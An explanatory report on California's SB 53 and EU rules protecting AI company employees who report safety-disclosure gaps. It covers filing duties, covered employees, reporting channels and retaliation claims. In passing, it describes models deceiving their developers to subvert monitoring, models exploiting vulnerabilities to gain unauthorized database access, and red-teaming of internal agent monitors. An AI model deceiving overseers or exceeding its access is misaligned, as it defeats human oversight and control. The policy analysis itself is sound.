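# Whistleblower protection for AI company employees as a check on safety disclosures

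## What must AI companies disclose about safety, and what can filings leave out?

Whistleblower protection laws forbid employers from punishing workers for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. Two now cover companies that build the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and has a chapter for AI employees. The older EU Whistleblower Directive covers many industries and has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026.

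Both laws operate alongside a newer duty on AI developers to publish, or send to an authority, accounts of how they keep their models from causing severe harm. These filings include safety frameworks, reports on particular models and incident reports. Employees can often tell whether a company works the way its filing describes, but outside readers rarely can. A disclosure gap exists when a company does something different from what it has stated or implied in a filing about a safety method. Much of the case for protecting AI employees is that they are best placed to notice these gaps.

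SB 53 is California's second attempt at such a law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and convened a working group, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". The legislature tried to put that advice into law with SB 53, though the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), called it much narrower than SB 1047. SB 53 does not require the annual independent audits that SB 1047 would have, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it also dropped a requirement to disclose testing.

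### The four filings under SB 53

The duties depend on a developer's size. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

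Only the large ones must have a frontier AI framework. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a document describing how it approaches ten matters:

1. building national, international and industry standards into the framework;
2. setting and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
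3. applying mitigations;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the framework;
7. securing unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model);
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing all this internally;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the mechanisms meant to oversee it.

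The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

California does not tell a company which tests to run, but it requires the company to "comply with" its own framework. A company therefore breaks the law if it skips a test it committed to there.

The transparency report is due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give their website, a way to contact them, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps taken to follow the framework. They can include this information in a system card, a technical document that companies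 already often publish with a model.

The Act does not require a transparency report for a model that a company uses only internally, because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. But a large frontier developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets. OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

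Every frontier developer, regardless of revenue, must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, which is not necessarily OES. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warned company lawyers in February 2026 that the Act does not define "discover", even though the clock starts at discovery. The OES reporting mechanism has to collect only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved.

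### What counts as a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident

Nearly all of these duties turn on two definitions, and both are narrow.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also be giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

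The Act excludes information that anyone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially. It also does not count a fall in a company's share value as property damage.

The filing duties cover four kinds of critical safety incident:

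1. someone without authorization gets into a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and a person dies or suffers physical injury as a result;
2. a catastrophic risk becomes reality and does harm;
3. a frontier model gets out of control, and this kills or physically injures someone;
4. a frontier model uses deception against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, when no test designed to provoke such behaviour is under way, and does so in a way that shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

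Three of the four categories of reportable incident require that harm has already happened. Under this definition, the theft of a model's weights is not reportable if nobody is hurt. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should implement the Act, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point out that models have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to external databases. If nobody is injured and the losses stay well below a billion dollars, such an episode seems to fall outside the first three categories. It would count under the fourth only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way described, so the company might not have to report it.

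### False statements, penalties and redactions

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Both prohibitions exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A company that honestly and reasonably believed its monitoring worked is therefore not liable for having said so if the monitoring later turns out to have failed.

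The penalty clause in AGORA's full-text archive of *California SB 53* (2025) covers four violations: failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state Attorney General can sue for them. For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. The clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the Act without facing this penalty. Late amendments had softened the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that they added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and made the internal-use assessments confidential.

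Companies may also redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Act does not assign anyone to check routinely whether redactions were necessary.

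### Which companies are covered

The Act has no official register of large frontier developers, and published counts differ. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* estimated five to eight companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also put the compute threshold several orders of magnitude above existing training runs, which would leave almost no company covered and looks like a mistake. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts already placed a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to follow soon. By July 2026 the count was still "only a handful" of models, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, with projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

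The companies' own actions are probably better evidence than these estimates. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework in 2026, designed to fit the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) observes that the framework's promise about updates follows the California statute almost word for word. These two companies can be most safely counted as covered. xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft probably meet the revenue test, so the case for including them depends on outside estimates of how much computing power they have used.

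Any list of covered companies will date quickly, since a company is covered as soon as it starts a large enough training run and has enough revenue. A company can also have a safety policy without being covered. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published policies, including Cohere, Naver and Magic. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

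### The European counterpart

In the EU, the equivalent documents go mainly to the regulator. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, who can sign a Code of Practice that explains how to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must maintain a safety and security framework and send the AI Office each update. They must also send it a model report describing, among other things, how the company has used and expects to use the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

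California requires AI companies to publish transparency reports on a public website, while the comparable EU rules require them to report directly to regulators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The EU's AI Office may well learn more than readers of California's public filings, but researchers, journalists and rival companies' safety teams cannot compare what they know about a company with a report they have never seen.

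### How a truthful filing can leave the method unknown

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten matters and to provide "summaries" of assessments, but the company chooses the wording and level of detail. Suppose a company states in its framework that it monitors internal use of its models for signs of sabotage. That would be true whether software reads every transcript and a person follows up each alarm, or software samples one transcript in a hundred and someone skims the results once a week. Nothing in SB 53 clearly obliges the company to say which it does.

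The ban on misleading statements partly limits this. A literally true sentence can still mislead, so the second company in the example might be in legal trouble if it had implied full coverage. But a statement can be general without being misleading, and the wording that commits a company to the least is usually the safest legally.

The rules are least specific about internal use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information a developer should disclose about models it runs in-house. Their own list of what an overseer would want to know includes how long the models typically work without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to train or prompt a model to fool the company's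 monitors and, if so, whether the model succeeded. A company could leave all of this out of its quarterly summary without stating anything inaccurate.

Frameworks also change, and the changes are easy to miss. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For 64% of the material changes, someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if the account only has to mention the class of commitment that changed. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and companies left weakenings unidentified more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%).

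These figures are tentative because Zhu, the sole author, designed the coding scheme, a language model did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the material independently. The gap between 64% and 30% also shows how much the result depends on what counts as telling the reader. The corpus includes voluntary frameworks from before SB 53, so the figures are not a count of violations. SB 53 requires a justification for a material modification but not a list of what changed, so a company can explain at length why it revised its framework and leave readers to find the missing commitment themselves. A company can choose to show the changes, as Anthropic has done by publishing a marked-up comparison for every revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2.

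A disclosure mandate can yield little information, as another California law, AB 2013, has shown. It requires developers to publish documentation about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examined the first documents companies posted under the law. OpenAI's was short and listed its sources in broad classes, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering its generative AI services from advertising to YouTube. Companies have much the same incentive to write in generalities about catastrophic risk as they do about training data.

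Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group making a case for stronger federal rules, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues are more sympathetic to the Act and say it empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. But the statute has no audit or inspection procedure, and they too conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed a law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

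Outsiders can learn more about a company's safety when they have access to its internal systems. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR researcher, David Rein, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. He probably could not have found them by reading the company's framework.

### Why employees came into the picture

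Employees have that kind of access every working day. In 2024, the public learned that one leading company had given departing staff strong reasons not to talk about what they had seen.

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever disparaging the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many employees, that was most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on governance there, declined to sign and expected to lose his equity.

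OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained equity-cancellation terms and bore his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where those terms bound both sides.

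Such a promise covers criticism as well as secrets. If a former employee had signed one and then read a published safety commitment that did not match what they remembered, saying so in public would have put a large part of their savings at risk.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that AI companies held substantial non-public information about what their systems could do and how adequate their safeguards were, and had only weak obligations to share any of it with governments. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that covered risk-related concerns, set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, support a culture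 of open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

The letter's signatories also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An engineer who watched a company skip a safety test in 2024 might have had nothing unlawful to report, because no law required the test.

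Under SB 53, if a large developer has put the test in its filed framework, skipping it now violates state law, and certain employees can report the violation with legal protection. If the framework contains only a sentence about rigorous testing, the engineer is not much better off than in 2024.

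## Which employee reports does California's SB 53 protect?

Before SB 53, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protected employees in every industry who reported violations of the law. SB 53 left that section in force and added a chapter on AI companies, sections 1107 to 1107.2.

The older law covers only reports of violations, and the signatories of "A Right to Warn" had objected to that limit. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, argued in an earlier commentary that a new law for AI employees would probably be redundant in California unless it added protections, such as for reporting dangers to public health or safety. SB 53 added this protection, but only for some dangers and some employees.

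Every employee of an AI company may report a violation of SB 53 under section 1102.5. A smaller group, whom the Act calls covered employees, may also report certain dangers under section 1107.1, even if the company has broken no law. Protection depends on who makes the report, what it is about, who receives it and what the employee believes. Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5* (2026) and *California § 1107.1* (2025) reproduce the two provisions, which compare as follows.

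| | Section 1102.5 (older law) | Section 1107.1 (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee | A covered employee of a frontier developer |
| About what | A violation of a statute, rule or regulation | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules |
| To whom, outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
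| To whom, inside the company | A superior, or an employee with power to investigate or correct the problem | A superior, or a covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem |
| With what belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |

### Who counts as a covered employee?

Both laws protect only employees and, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, only those whose employment contracts are governed by California law. A California developer's staff in other states or countries may have to rely on other protections.

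A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Act doesn't list job titles, and it is hard to tell how junior an employee can be and still be covered. LawAI sets out a broad reading and a narrow one.

The broad reading starts from a small difference between two definitions of a critical safety incident. Unlike the definition that governs reports to OES, the one in section 1107 includes a theft of model weights that causes only damage to or loss of property. Anyone who works on keeping intruders out of the company's systems is in some sense addressing the risk of such a theft, so the whole information security staff might be covered employees. On this reading, covered employees could make up a substantial share of the company's staff.

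Under the narrow reading, only the safety team qualifies, or perhaps only its members who work on catastrophic risks. "Responsible for" would then mean something like "formally assigned to", which might exclude an engineer who maintains the software that safety tests run on.

LawAI thinks the wording is broad enough to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but it expects that a court may have to settle the question. The California Legislature included a clause telling courts to construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, which supports the broad reading. But the legislature also replaced a bill that protected employees generally with one that protected only this group, and a company's lawyers would argue that it must have meant to exclude many employees.

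Section 1107.1 requires every frontier developer to give its covered employees clear notice of their rights. The company can keep a notice posted in the workplace and ensure that new and remote covered employees get an equivalent, or it can send each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. The statute requires notice only to covered employees, although *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a summary for employers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes it as notice to all employees.

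If a company sends the annual notice only to covered employees, it has to decide who they are, and receiving the notice is some evidence that an employee is covered. The company does not have to decide this if it instead puts up a poster and gives the same text to every new employee. Employees must then work out for themselves whether they are covered, possibly on the day they are considering a report.

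### What can the report be about?

A covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, for instance by failing to report an incident or breaking a commitment in its own framework. Other employees can report the same violations under section 1102.5.

Only covered employees may report a danger that involves no violation. It must be a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" and result from a catastrophic risk, so the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage also applies here. The danger can come from the developer's smaller general-purpose models as well as its frontier models, because the whistleblower chapter refers to foundation models in general.

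Winshell (2025), in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, wrote that SB 53 protects employees only if the safety issue has already led to injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. The article's comparison table goes further and marks reports made before harm occurs as "Not protected".

The text of section 1107.1 does not limit protection to reports made after harm occurs. Most kinds of critical safety incident require harm, but the definition of an incident determines which employees are covered and what the company must report to OES, not what a covered employee may report. A danger can exist before anybody is hurt, and a company can break its framework without hurting anyone. The newspaper asked the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, whether the law protects employees who speak up before harm occurs. The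 wording of the statute supports his answer, "I think it would be before or after."

The critics' objection to the size of the threshold is much stronger. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a transparency group, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause so much damage. This overstates the burden, since the employee needs only reasonable cause for the belief, not proof. But the employee still needs grounds for thinking that the harm could pass the threshold, and there may be no good way to estimate a risk that has never materialized.

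LawAI has the same worry and expects the threshold to discourage reports. It points out that, read literally, a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. The harm must also come from a single incident, so if a model threatened hundreds of lives through separate events, an employee might not be able to report it as a catastrophic risk. The definition covers cyberattacks only if they happen without meaningful human oversight, so an employee could not use this provision to report the risk that a person will direct a model to carry out a cyberattack, however large.

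Covered employees are by definition the people who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but the Act does not protect them for warning about that risk as such. Suppose a security engineer finds that the company guards its model weights badly and believes a thief could use them to injure a few people. Managing this kind of risk makes her a covered employee, but the Act does not protect her for reporting the danger, because a few injuries are not a catastrophe. If the poor security also breaks a promise in the company's framework, the Act protects her for reporting the broken promise.

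### Who can receive the report?

Section 1107.1 gives a covered employee four possible recipients:

1. the Attorney General;
2. a federal authority;
3. anyone with authority over the employee;
4. another covered employee who has the power to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The employee can choose among them and does not have to try the company first.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, says it is unclear whether "Attorney General" in SB 53 means California's or that of the United States. This probably makes little difference, because SB 53 also protects reports to a "federal authority", which would include the US Attorney General. The lack of a definition of "federal authority" matters more. Luskin and LawAI both doubt whether the term includes a member of Congress. Luskin notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the federal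 law on corporate fraud, explicitly protects disclosures to Congress.

Covered employees may also call the whistleblower hotline that the state Attorney General runs under an older section of the Labor Code. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Attorney General, or the agency that receives the referral, must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review. LawAI's criticism that the outside channels have no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality is therefore too broad for the hotline. The committee describes no such duty after the initial review.

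The list omits OES, although OES receives the companies' own incident reports. Section 1102.5 still protects an employee who reports to OES, because it is a government agency, but only if the report is about a violation of law. A covered employee who wants to warn of a danger that breaks no law has to go to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

OES must run a mechanism for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. Employees can use it, but doing so does not in itself protect them from retaliation. If an employee reports an incident to OES five days after the company discovered it, section 1102.5 may not apply, because the company normally has 15 days to report and may not yet have violated anything. After the fifteenth day, an employee who has reason to think the company has not reported the incident has a much stronger claim to protection. LawAI observes that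 this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have reported an incident, so that employees do not file needless reports.

For reports inside the company, section 1102.5 lets an employee go to any colleague with the power to investigate the violation, while section 1107.1 also requires that colleague to be a covered employee. If a researcher reports a danger that breaks no law to a company lawyer who is neither her superior nor a covered employee, section 1107.1 may not protect her, so she would be safer telling her manager.

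Neither section protects a report to a journalist, the public, or an outside evaluator. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent, so the signatories of an open letter like "A Right to Warn" could not rely on it. If a company hides a bad result from a firm it hired to test its model, an employee who tells the firm has no protection under these sections, even though the firm may be better placed than any government office to understand the result.

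The same list determines which secrecy agreements are lawful. A frontier developer may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1107.1. An agreement like the ones OpenAI asked departing staff to sign in 2024 could not lawfully keep a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, though these sections would not stop it from barring newspaper interviews. The law is a little less clear for other employees. Section 1102.5 forbids rules, regulations and policies that block reports but does not mention contracts, and SB 53's ban on contracts that block section 1102.5 reports applies only to covered employees. Still, a company would have trouble arguing that a form signed by every new hire is not a policy.

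### What must the employee believe, and how does the internal channel work?

Under both sections, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows what the law requires it to show. An employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected. LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law. Luskin objects that the Act asks for more than a good-faith belief. An honest belief is enough for good faith, but reasonable cause also requires some basis, such as a test log or an email, that would persuade a sensible person in the same position.

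Large frontier developers, but not smaller ones, must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report dangers and violations anonymously.

The company must update the person who made the report every month on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken. Since that person may be anonymous, the company needs a way to reply without knowing who they are, such as a numbered mailbox. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. LawAI regards this quarterly sharing as the most important feature of the channel, because it shows the board what employees are worried about and how managers have dealt with it.

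If a covered employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company's duty to share does not apply to that person, but the exception does not expressly forbid the company from informing them.

The Act also does not define "reasonable." LawAI warns that employees may be reluctant to use a channel run by the company's own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report. The company does not have to open the channel to employees who are not covered. If it does, LawAI believes section 1102.5 would protect those who use it to report a violation, because the channel leads to people who can investigate. But LawAI also notes that a company could probably guess who wrote an anonymous report, and more easily if fewer people could have written it. The Act does not explicitly prohibit a company from trying to identify the author.

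A covered employee can use SB 53's internal reporting channel if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a danger or a violation. To claim protection from retaliation under section 1107.1, however, she needs reasonable cause. Suppose a researcher hears from two colleagues that managers switched off a monitoring system during a long internal run. She believes them and reports it anonymously. The company finds that the story was false, works out that she wrote the report and takes her off her project. She used the channel as the Act intends, but if a court decides that her colleagues' account was not reasonable cause, she has no claim under section 1107.1, which also created the channel. LawAI identified this gap, which poses the most risk to employees with early, incomplete evidence, even though an internal channel would seem to suit them best.

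### One fact and three people

Suppose a large frontier developer has promised in its published framework to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. It then releases a model without running the test. Three people see that the line for this test was left blank on the release checklist: a safety researcher who designs such tests, an engineer who works on the company's chatbot app, and a contractor hired as a red-teamer (someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses).

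The researcher is a covered employee under any reading of the definition. Failing to follow the framework violates SB 53, and the blank line gives her reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. She can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate it, or through the anonymous channel. Section 1102.5 also allows her to tell OES.

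The engineer is probably not a covered employee. He can still report the violation to the Attorney General, OES or his manager under section 1102.5, but he may not have access to the anonymous channel.

Neither law protects the red-teamer if she is an independent contractor. She could argue that she is an employee in substance. LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could make this argument, and Greenberg Traurig notes that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies liable as joint employers. But she would have to make the argument after losing the work. If she is on the staff of an outside testing firm, section 1102.5 may bar the firm from punishing her, since the text does not limit reports to the employer's own violations, but it would not require the developer to keep hiring the firm.

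In a variation on this case, the company's framework promises only to "consider biological risks" before release. The company runs the test, and the results suggest that the model would give expert-level help with a weapon. Managers release the model anyway and publish a summary of the results that is general but not misleading. The company may have broken no law, but the researcher can still report the danger if she has reasonable cause to think it is specific and substantial. The engineer cannot rely on either section, and the red-teamer is no better off than in the original case.

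A vaguely worded framework also means fewer people can safely report what the company is doing, because anyone outside the covered group is protected only if there is a violation.

### What the late amendments removed

The July 2025 version of the bill would have treated the red-teamer differently. It protected employees and contractors of large developers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It would also have barred contracts that stopped outside firms working on catastrophic risk, or their employees, from taking information to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The governor's working group had also recommended protecting contractors and third parties.

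Amendments made between 2 and 5 September removed most of this. The San Francisco Public Press compared drafts and found that dozens of lines of the bill had been replaced. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes made to address the opposition's concerns. The same round of amendments added the restriction to employees responsible for incident risk.

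Legislators also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk after July, which accounts for two of LawAI's complaints about it. The July text covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final Act covers only a single incident. The July text also counted a model's ability to assist in a cyberattack, whereas the Act requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. Legislators broadened the definition in one respect, by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

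It is not publicly known who asked for the whistleblower amendments. Wiener told the newspaper he could not recall the details, his office said it was unable to answer, and the Senate Rules Committee released no communications with him or his staff. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the fullest defense of the amendments. He said AI companies worried about insiders revealing proprietary information, and that if the law protected too many people, the number who might use it unfairly would go "really high".

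The concern about trade secrets is reasonable for disclosures to the press, but the bill did not need to protect those. Both the July version and the final Act list government authorities and people inside the company as recipients, and the Act exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. A contractor who tells the Attorney General about a skipped test does not give a competitor anything. Excluding contractors spares companies some unfounded complaints, and the investigations that might follow, but it excludes more reports than is necessary to protect trade secrets.

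### Is the protection an illusion?

The title of Winshell's article calls the protections an illusion, and KALW (2026), a Bay Area public radio station, aired the same criticism in March. Luskin concludes that the Act's vague definitions leave it "all but unusable" for whistleblowers. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that it found the narrowing "concerning". LawAI, however, calls the whistleblower provisions a partial success.

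They disagree largely because they give different weight to section 1102.5. LawAI considers the Act's major achievement to be that employees can now report many more safety problems to the authorities, mainly because the transparency rules turn a broken safety promise into a violation that any employee can report. Winshell's comparison table shows only "an employee in a narrow safety role" as protected. Luskin mentions the clause that preserves existing whistleblower rights but finds its meaning unclear. LawAI's reading is more convincing because the clause refers specifically to the rights of non-covered employees to report violations of SB 53.

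The protection is therefore not an "illusion" for an employee who has noticed a disclosure gap that amounts to a violation. The critics are more accurate about dangers that break no law. Wiener called protection for reports of these dangers "a very bold new step", but the newspaper found that federal aviation, motor vehicle and railroad laws had protected such reports for years, without limiting protection to safety staff or requiring a catastrophe.

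Those federal laws also protect contractors, and both LawAI and the critics fault SB 53 for not doing so. The San Francisco Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. LawAI adds that frontier companies frequently rely on contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. Some of the people who run the tests described in a company's filings therefore have no protection under SB 53 if they report that the descriptions are false.

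## What happens if the company dismisses the employee?

A company that dismisses an employee for making a protected report breaks the law, but it usually faces no consequences unless the employee brings a claim. She may have to do this without a salary, and the company holds most of the evidence about why it dismissed her. SB 53 is meant to reduce this disadvantage by requiring the company to prove part of the case.

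### How does an employee prove retaliation?

Suppose a safety researcher reports to the Attorney General that her company skipped a test it had promised in its framework. Three weeks later the company dismisses her, saying she missed deadlines, and she sues under section 1107.1.

The employee must first show that she is covered and that her report was protected. She must then show that the report was a "contributing factor" in her dismissal, though it need not be the only reason or even the main one. The people who dismissed her must also have known or suspected that she made the report.

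At this stage, she must prove her case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means persuading the court that her account is more likely true than not. An email in which her manager complains about the report might be enough. A dismissal three weeks after the report would also help her case, though the timing could be a coincidence.

If she succeeds, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. Section 1107.1, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires "clear and convincing evidence" of "legitimate, independent reasons". That means evidence that makes a fact highly probable, which is a higher standard than the ordinary civil one, a preponderance of the evidence, but lower than the criminal one, proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts do not work in percentages, but suppose the court thinks there is about a 60% chance that the missed deadlines alone would have cost her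 the job. The company would win under the ordinary civil standard but loses under this one. To strengthen its case, it could produce written warnings from before her report, or show that it had dismissed other people for missing similar deadlines.

The researcher can win even if she did miss the deadlines, because she does not have to prove that the company's explanation is false. The California Supreme Court settled this for reports under section 1102.5 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), and SB 53 copies the two-step test that the court was interpreting. An engineer who is not a covered employee under SB 53 therefore gets the same test under section 1102.5 if he reports a violation of law.

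LawAI counts this reversal of the burden of proof among the Act's advantages. The reversal is only partial, because the employee still has to prove the parts of section 1107.1 that are hardest to interpret, including who is covered and what counts as a danger from a catastrophic risk. EU law goes further and presumes that the employee was dismissed because of the report.

### What can the employee win, and does it deter the company?

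A lawsuit can take years, so the Act lets a covered employee ask a superior court for a temporary order while her case continues. The court could, for instance, order the company to take her back. She does not have to prove her whole case first, because under the Act the court "shall" issue appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law.

When the court decides whether a temporary order is "just and proper", it must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees as well as the harm to the dismissed employee. Messages from colleagues who say they have stopped raising concerns could therefore help her get the order.

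The company cannot put the order on hold by appealing. In California, an appeal normally suspends an injunction that requires someone to act, such as by reinstating an employee, but SB 53 makes an exception for injunctions under section 1107.1. However, a temporary order does not stop the company from disciplining or dismissing her for conduct unrelated to her retaliation claim. A company that says it dismissed her for misconduct will presumably argue that the misconduct was unrelated to her claim, so the two sides may dispute the reason for the dismissal within weeks rather than years.

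If the employee wins, the court may order the company to pay her reasonable attorney's fees, which makes it easier for her to find a lawyer if she has no income. Section 1107.1 does not mention damages, but it preserves every other remedy under California law, and LawAI expects a successful whistleblower to be entitled to damages. An AI researcher's lost pay and company shares could be worth a lot.

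The company can also face a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation under section 1102.5, an amount SB 53 did not raise. LawAI says this will not deter a large frontier developer, and that seems right, since a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in $10,000 in less than eleven minutes. The maximum penalty for breaking its framework is a hundred times larger than the maximum for dismissing the employee who reported the violation.

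Damages are a more serious threat, though a company that pays its researchers this well can probably afford to compensate a few of them. The company may worry more about the lawsuit itself. To meet the clear and convincing standard, it would have to produce evidence of how it investigated the employee, who decided to dismiss her and how it treated other employees for the same conduct. Her lawyers could also ask for internal messages about the safety problem she reported. A company that wants to keep its safety practices private has a good reason to avoid this, but only if it expects her to sue.

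Another weakness, according to LawAI, is that SB 53 does not protect family members. In the San Francisco Bay Area, both members of a couple often work in the AI industry, so an employee may worry about her husband's job as well as her own. Section 1102.5 does forbid an employer from punishing an employee because a relative made a report protected by that section, but this does not help if the reported danger broke no law.

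### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

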